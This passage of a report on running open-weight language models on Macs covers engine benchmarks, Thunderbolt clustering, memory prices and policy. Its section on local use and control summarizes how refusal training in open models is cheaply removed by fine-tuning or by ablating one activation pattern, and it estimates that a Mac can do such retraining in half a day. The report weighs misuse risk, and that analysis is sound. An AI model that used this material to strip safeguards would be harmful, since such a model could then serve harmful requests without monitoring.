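Only vllm-metal got much of this benefit on both workloads. Its throughput rose by a factor of 3.65 on chat prompts and 2.71 on agent prompts when the number of simultaneous requests went from 1 to 16. With 16 agent requests running, its median time to first token was 219 milliseconds, compared with 655 milliseconds for SGLang and more than a second for the other engines that completed the test. On chat prompts, most of the others gained less than 30%, slowed down or failed.

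The engines also differ in how much memory they leave for other apps. On agent prompts, memory use across the whole Mac stayed near 35 GB with vllm-metal, however many requests were running. With Ollama it was already about 50 GB with one request, and with SGLang it peaked at 61 GB. SGLang still completed every request, but it left little memory for other apps, such as a browser.

### What padding costs

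MLX LM pads every prompt in a batch to the length of the longest. Zhang and colleagues gave it prompts of 30,000, 5,000 and 10 tokens. These total 35,010 tokens, but the padded batch has 3 × 30,000 = 90,000 positions, so 61% of it is padding. The KV cache is padded the same way. For Qwen3-8B, which needs about 147 kilobytes of cache per token, padding on this scale would increase the cache from about 5 GB to 13 GB.

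On an M1 Pro with 32 GB, running the prompts together took 2.5 times as long as running them one after another. macOS was so short of memory that it compressed parts of the KV cache, and each decode step then had to decompress and recompress them. The user would notice the computer slowing down but see no error message. On an M1 Max with 64 GB, running the prompts together took almost no longer than running them one after another.

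An engine can avoid this waste by placing the prompts end to end and storing the cache in small blocks that it adds as the text grows. vllm-metal does both, and it can process a new prompt in the same pass that continues other answers. Hugging Face Transformers also has these features, yet its chat throughput rose by only 23% at sixteen requests. The benefit evidently depends heavily on how well developers implement the features for Apple's GPU.

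### Larger models narrow the gap

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent prompts on a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits, because few people buy a 64 GB Mac to run a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They used the three engines that had passed every check. Going from one request to four raised throughput from 3.9 to 5.2 tokens per second in vllm-metal, from 3.8 to 4.7 in llama.cpp and from 4.7 to 5.9 in oMLX.

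These speeds look poor because they include the time spent processing prompts. With a single request, llama.cpp took about 8 seconds to produce the first token and then generated roughly 9.6 tokens per second, close to the bandwidth limit of about 10.7. Most of the time went into processing the prompt (prefill), which already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, so parallel requests could not help much. oMLX had the highest throughput, but with four parallel requests its median wait for the first token was 24 seconds, about twice that of the other programs, because it processes one prompt at a time while the rest queue.

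At 4 bits, vllm-metal had the shortest average wait for the first token with four requests on the same model. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its throughput was 4% to 17% higher than oMLX's, depending on how oMLX cached earlier prompts. Each setup ran only once, so the 4% difference may be noise. For one person sending one request at a time, these results give little reason to prefer vllm-metal.

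### Joining Macs over Thunderbolt

Two Macs linked by a Thunderbolt cable can hold a model that is too big for either one. In pipeline parallelism, the first Mac holds the early layers and the second holds the rest. Each token passes through one Mac and then the other, so with a single request one Mac is always idle. In tensor parallelism, each Mac holds part of every layer, and both work on the same token at once. This can be faster, but the Macs have to exchange results within every layer.

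Those exchanges make delay on the link critical. macOS now supports RDMA over Thunderbolt 5, which lets one Mac access another's memory without going through the usual networking software. Jeff Geerling reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that this cuts the delay from 300 microseconds to under 50. In a model with 40 layers and two exchanges per layer, the total delay would fall from 24 milliseconds per token to less than 4. A single Mac running at 67 tokens per second needs only 15 milliseconds per token, so with the longer delay, adding a second Mac would slow generation down.

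Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on two M4 Pro Mac minis with 64 GB each, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 8 bits. The table gives decode speed after a 512-token prompt.

| Program | Method | One Mac, tokens/s | Two Macs, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXO | Tensor parallelism, RDMA | 66.8 | 87.0 |
| MLX LM | Tensor parallelism, RDMA | 49.3 | 63.3 |
| llama.cpp | Pipeline parallelism, ordinary networking | 40.0 | 32.4 |

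Adding a second Mac made EXO generate text 30% faster and llama.cpp 19% slower. Llama.cpp also used a slower kind of connection, so it is unclear how much of its slowdown came from splitting the model into a pipeline. Even with a perfect connection, though, a pipeline could not have sped up a single request. Prefill gained more from the second Mac because it involves more calculation for each exchange between the machines. EXO's time to process a 4,096-token prompt fell from 4.5 seconds to 2.5.

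EXO's lead warrants some caution because of who took part in the study, but MLX LM improved by nearly the same proportion. The model also fits on one of these Macs, so the test measures the overhead of splitting a model across machines, not how well a cluster runs a model too large for one Mac.

EXO Labs has also linked different kinds of computer. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes a setup in which Nvidia's DGX Spark handled prefill and an M3 Ultra handled decode. EXO Labs reported a 2.8-fold speedup with Llama-3.1 8B and an 8,192-token prompt. Each machine did the phase it was better at, since the M3 Ultra had high memory bandwidth but no Neural Accelerators in its GPU. The M5 Ultra has them, so it should gain less from this pairing.

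### The M5 Ultra and the DGX Spark

Apple's M5 Ultra reads memory at 1.2 TB/s, 50% faster than the M3 Ultra, and Apple says its peak AI computing speed is up to 4.3 times as high. *Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra* (Lawton, 2026) compared the two chips on a Python debugging task, using machines with 256 GB of memory each. The M5 Ultra was 42% faster on the dense Qwen 3.8 27B and 66% faster on Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters. It ran Flash-Next at 114 tokens per second from a 109 GB file, which is about 7 bits per weight. The 42% gain is close to what the extra bandwidth would produce, but the 66% gain is larger, so other improvements to the chip must have helped.

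The website RigBase collects results that oMLX users have published for much longer prompts. The Flash-Next figures below come from its page *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026), the DeepSeek figures from *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026), and the figures for Tencent's model from *Apple M5 Ultra 80-core 256GB (oMLX oQ4h + MTP)* (2026).

| Model | Quantization | Prompt length, tokens | Prefill, tokens/s | Decode, tokens/s |
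|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 6-bit | 131,072 | 4,076 | 96.5 |
| Tencent Hy4 Flash | 4-bit | 32,000–200,000 | about 2,600 | 52–56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about 2-bit | 1,000–195,000 | about 2,000 | 28–114 |

The Flash-Next user waited 32 seconds for the first token after submitting a prompt as long as a novel. The model then generated text faster than most people read.

All three runs used speculative decoding, in which the model, or a small added part of it, guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses together. When the guesses are right, reading the weights once yields several tokens, so the decode speed can exceed the usual bandwidth limit. The speedup is greater for predictable text, and code is fairly predictable. RigBase also lists an M5 Ultra with more GPU cores that ran Flash-Next through llama.cpp at 41.7 tokens per second, with a similar amount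 of text and no speculative decoding. The engines also differ, so speculative decoding may not account for the whole gap.

For *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) made Flash-Next the default model for two personal assistants and found that they stayed fast as sessions grew longer. Viticci still gives Nvidia's RTX 5090 an edge, but only for models that fit on the card, and considers the best cloud models better and often faster than local ones.

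The DGX Spark, a small desktop built around the GB10 chip, is closer to a Mac in design, with 128 GB of unified memory and 273 GB/s of bandwidth. Tom's Hardware says in the headline of its *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* that the Mac outpaces it. This is consistent with the two machines' bandwidth, which limits Qwen3.8-27B at 4.5 bits per weight to about 79 tokens per second on the M5 Ultra and 18 on the Spark without speculative decoding. For larger models, Tom's Hardware calls special engine "recipes" mandatory in the headline of *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*.

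### Where Nvidia's software is ahead

Nvidia's advantage is clearest when many requests run at once. Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompts on a DGX Spark and an M5 Pro, a mid-range chip with slightly more bandwidth than the Spark. The table shows total output from the fastest engine on each machine, with all models at 16 bits.

| Model and prompts | M5 Pro, 1 request | Spark, 1 request | M5 Pro, 16 requests | Spark, 16 requests |
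|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 113 | 107 | 456 | 935 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, agent | 77 | 79 | 297 | 684 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, chat | 24 | 20 | 152 | 239 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, agent | 22 | 18 | 64 | 226 |

With one request, the Mac matched or slightly outperformed the Spark, but with sixteen, the Spark produced 1.6 to 3.6 times as much as the Mac. The contrast was clearest with SGLang, which ran Qwen3-0.6B on agent prompts at about 81 tokens per second on the Mac and 83 on the Spark with one request. At sixteen requests, its speed fell to 45 on the Mac and rose to 384 on the Spark.

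The machines have different GPUs and ran different versions of the engines, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to software alone. But llama.cpp scaled poorly on the Spark too, with agent throughput increasing by a factor of only 1.4, which suggests that good hardware is not enough for good scaling. An M5 Ultra has nearly four times the M5 Pro's bandwidth and would be much faster than the Mac in this test, but it would run the same Mac engines. Community results for a larger model also show modest gains from parallel requests. In oMLX's *Qwen3.6-27B-oQ8-fp16-mtp*, an M5 Max went from 29.5 tokens per second with one request to 43.4 with four.

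Engineers have spent years tuning vLLM and SGLang for data centers that use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The tools for writing fast code for Apple's GPUs are less mature, so supporting a new model design takes more work. SGLang can run both Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on Nvidia hardware but neither on a Mac. But Mac support is improving quickly. In April 2026, only two of the nine engines, llama.cpp and vllm-metal, supported both model families; by August, five did.

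## How far does this hardware help open-weight models to spread?

The spread of an open-weight model can mean that more people can download it, that more can run it, or that more actually use it. Apple's hardware affects who can run a model but not who can download it, and the number of people who can run a model is a poor guide to how many do.

### From a leak to a download button

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a public link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already made.

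Many people who had the model files could not run the larger versions. At 16 bits per weight, the 65-billion-parameter version needed 130 GB of memory, more than any single graphics card had at the time. Quantization and llama.cpp soon let ordinary MacBooks run the smaller versions, with the 7-billion-parameter model taking about 4 GB.

Developers now publish weights on purpose. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces an 816-billion-parameter model, available through Hugging Face and the catalogs of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta says everyone should be free to run advanced models at home, and names a pair of Mac Studios as the way to do it. Now that the weights are easy to get, the harder part is finding a computer with enough memory.

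### How many people run models on Macs?

Zhang and colleagues collected usage figures on May 3, 2026. MLX LM had 1.45 million downloads a month from PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The mlx-community collection on Hugging Face held 4,710 converted models. Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac software, installed Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio on Macs hundreds of thousands of times a year.

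None of these figures is a count of people. PyPI records a download whenever a computer fetches the package, including when a developer's automatic tests reinstall it. A project that runs such tests 50 times a day would produce 1,500 downloads a month, so fewer than a thousand such projects could account for all 1.45 million. The collection's total includes several versions of the same model at different levels of quantization, and some may have hardly any users.

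The figures also leave out some users. LM Studio includes MLX, so its users don't need to download MLX LM from PyPI, and Homebrew's figures don't include people who download Ollama from its website. Many people clearly run local models on Macs, but these counts can't show whether there are hundreds of thousands of them or millions.

Wccftech's *Apple M3 Ultra Mac Studio Only Available In The 96GB Memory Configuration* reports that Apple told investors in spring 2026 that the supply of Mac minis and Mac Studios would take months to catch up with demand, and named AI agents as a major reason. Some buyers may run an agent program on the Mac while the model runs in a data center, so this demand does not measure local use either.

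Some people rely on local models every day. *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* (Viticci, 2026) describes agents that run DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a 512 GB Mac Studio and continually sort notes and sources for a long software review. Apple lent Viticci the machine. It also lent Geerling a cluster of Macs with 1.5 TB of memory, which cost just under $40,000, and Geerling admitted being unable to justify spending that much. Because both enthusiasts borrowed their computers, their experience shows what is possible but is little evidence of what people will buy.

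### Which models fit on which Macs?

The table applies the earlier memory rule, at 4.5 bits per weight, to five models current in late 2026. The parameter counts come from Apple, Meta and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4.5 bits | Cheapest suitable Mac, or cluster of up to four | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | M6 Mac mini, 32 GB | Probably under $2,499 |
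| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 72 GB | M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 96 GB | $5,499 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 180 GB | M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 256 GB | About $9,500 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 459 GB | Four M5 Ultra Mac Studios, 256 GB each | About $38,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,575 GB | Four M5 Ultra Mac Studios, 512 GB each | About $89,200 |

The Mac Studio prices come from TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Apple charges $4,000 to upgrade from 96 to 256 GB of memory on the faster version of the M5 Ultra, and the table is based on the assumption that the upgrade costs the same on the cheaper version. The Mac mini price is only an upper limit, based on the $2,499 that Tom's Hardware gives for the cheapest Mac Studio.

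Qwen3.8-27B fits comfortably in 32 GB of memory at moderate context lengths. *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the MLX version at 16.1 GB and recommends a 32 GB Mac mini as the cheaper entry point for models of this size. Only one layer in four keeps a KV cache that grows with the text, so 32,000 tokens add about 2 GB. But at the model's limit of 262,144 tokens, the cache reaches 16 GB, and the total no longer fits in 32 GB.

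Mistral Medium 3.5 is a tighter fit than the table shows. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports that the model used up to 158 GB of memory at 8 bits per weight with 65,536 tokens of context, about 30 GB more than the weights alone. The same overhead at 4.5 bits would bring the total to roughly 102 GB, so a 96 GB Mac could handle short prompts but not very long ones. Popular AI describes the 128 GB M5 Max as similarly priced, though it has half the bandwidth.

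Muse Spark Open is slightly too large to run on one 512 GB Mac. In the 4-bit format Apple used, it takes 493 GB, somewhat more than the rule predicts, and Apple says the additional working memory puts it over the limit. Meta's setup guide therefore specifies two 512 GB Macs or four 256 GB Macs. A trillion-parameter model such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro needs about 560 GB for its weights alone.

Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest among large open models. Hy4 has 774 billion parameters and would take about 435 GB of memory, so one 512 GB Mac could probably hold it, with little memory left for long texts. Kimi would need a cluster that costs as much as several cars. Heavier quantization can fit a large model on a cheaper machine, as with the 2-bit DeepSeek model in the previous section, but it reduces the model's quality.

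### The memory shortage

These prices are much higher than they were in 2025. When Apple launched the M3 Ultra in March of that year, a Mac Studio with 512 GB cost $9,499. MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage* (2026) reported that Apple withdrew that option in March 2026. Apple also raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000, and by May it had withdrawn that upgrade too.

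The M5 Ultra brought back large memory options at a far higher price. Apple opened orders for the 512 GB version on October 28 (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). It costs $22,299 with 1 TB of storage. Apple quoted delivery for late November to early December, so the first buyers should be receiving theirs about now.

TechRadar calculates that upgrading from 96 to 512 GB of memory cost $9.62 per gigabyte on the M3 Ultra and costs $37.26 on the M5 Ultra. According to figures it cites from the research firm IDC, memory costs rose about 350% in a year, which would account for the whole increase. Apple does not publish its component costs, so outsiders can't tell how much is profit. The last 256 GB costs about $45 per gigabyte. Two 256 GB machines now cost less than one with 512 GB (Pandey, 2026, *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*).

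Three 512 GB Mac Studios would match the memory of Geerling's cluster and cost about $66,900. They would be faster, but for anyone who mainly needs capacity, running the largest models at home became less affordable during 2026. Smaller models kept improving meanwhile, so people with ordinary Macs could still do more than before.

### How long does frontier performance take to reach a home computer?

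The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that anyone with a top gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. That gap is the time between a leading model of any size reaching a score and an open model small enough for the card matching it. Epoch AI compared scores on two tests of science and general knowledge, a combined index of many tests, and a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

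Epoch did not test Macs, but a Mac with 48 GB of memory can hold the models that fit on an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. The models would be just as capable on the Mac, but often slower.

More recent estimates cover open models of any size, including many that need a cluster of Macs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from the roughly three months Epoch measured in October 2025. It compares the gap on Epoch's combined index to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is probably longer for someone with a 32 GB Mac, since few of the best open models fit in its memory.

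Public tests may also overstate the performance of open models. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not. Epoch similarly warns that the real lag for small models may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months.

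Models with similar scores on short questions can perform very differently on long tasks. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. On a single-step test, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

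Speed also matters more on long tasks. At 4.5 bits, Qwen3.8-27B can generate at most about 11 tokens per second on an M6 without speculative decoding. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens would need at least two and a half hours, compared with 14 minutes on an RTX 5090 and 21 minutes on an M5 Ultra. Developers are now designing models for this kind of work, such as Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for local agents that runs on Macs through MLX. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the model generates 236 tokens per second for a single user on an RTX 5090 with speculative decoding.

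### Local use and the case for control

A company that offers a model over the internet can log requests, block dangerous ones and close the accounts of people who keep making them. It can also withdraw the model if someone discovers a serious problem. It can do none of this once the model runs on someone else's Mac. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, gives these as reasons why misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

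Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and says the model showed strong safeguards in tests. But anyone with the weights can train the model further to weaken its refusals. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that they could switch off refusals in 13 open models without retraining, by removing a single pattern from the models' internal activity. People also share altered models online, so users can download one instead of altering a model themselves.

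How dangerous this spread is depends on what the models can do. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a closed model becomes able to break into well-defended systems and its developer relies on monitoring to prevent misuse, defenders may have only a few months before an open model offers similar abilities without monitoring. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) similarly expects frontier capabilities to be widely available and unrestricted on consumer hardware in under a year. That forecast depends on a few companies continuing to publish the weights of strong models, which they could stop doing.

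Apple's computers add less to this risk than the general argument implies, because people can already run the same weights on rented servers. Meta lists seven companies that host Muse Spark Open, and Artificial Analysis lists more than twenty hosting options for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These hosts can monitor requests, but a customer can instead rent a bare server and load an altered model onto it. Renting a server to run a very large model for a week of criminal work would be far cheaper than buying $38,000 worth of Macs. Owning the Macs does give the user more secrecy, because no hosting company has their account or payment records, and no host can cut off their access.

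For small models, a Mac adds little to what an ordinary gaming PC can do. Unified memory makes the most difference for models of roughly 30 to 500 GB, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, which are too big for a gaming card but fit on one Mac. Whether private access to such models adds much danger depends on what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should compare the risk from open models in general with the risk from closed models and existing tools such as web search, and finds that most studies had not done so. Similarly, much of the evidence on safeguards shows that people can remove them easily, but not how much more harm they then do.

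Local use also has benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. A lawyer or doctor can analyze confidential files without sending them to another company, although an agent that searches the web still reveals its searches. A business can keep using a model after its developer raises prices or retires it. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, including how its safeguards fail. A rule that stopped people from running open models at home would take these benefits from everyone, while determined criminals could still rent a server abroad.

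### Do chip rules cover desktop computers?

US export controls on AI chips mostly concern processors for data centers. Under the October 2023 rules, a chip's score is its peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall under the main control only if they score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 5090 exceeds that, so Nvidia made a slower version for China.

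The M5 Ultra falls well below the rules' threshold of 4,800. The GPU in the M5 Pro reached 30.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second in Bryngelson's test, and the largest M5 Ultra has about four times as many GPU cores. That implies about 124 trillion operations per second and a score of roughly 2,000. A cluster of four would exceed 4,800 in total, but the rules score each chip separately.

The score used in US export controls measures arithmetic performance but not memory capacity. An RTX 5090 is above the limit and a Mac with 512 GB of memory is not, although the Mac can run models that are too large for the card's memory. The US added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but these cover the stacked memory in data-center accelerators, and Macs use a low-power type similar to the memory in phones.

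The emphasis on arithmetic makes more sense for training, which takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one M5 Ultra more than 600 years at full speed. In Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, Likhomanenko explains how to spread training across several Macs, but four machines would still need 150 years. Desktop Macs therefore do little to undermine controls meant to slow the training of new frontier models.

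Changing an existing model takes far less computing. Retraining the same 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, more than enough to remove its refusals, would take an M5 Ultra about four hours at full speed and perhaps half a day in practice. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places the resulting duties on the model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute, far more than a Mac can supply in half a day. Rules based on computing power can still apply to the company that trains and publishes the weights, but they barely restrict what people do with the weights afterwards.
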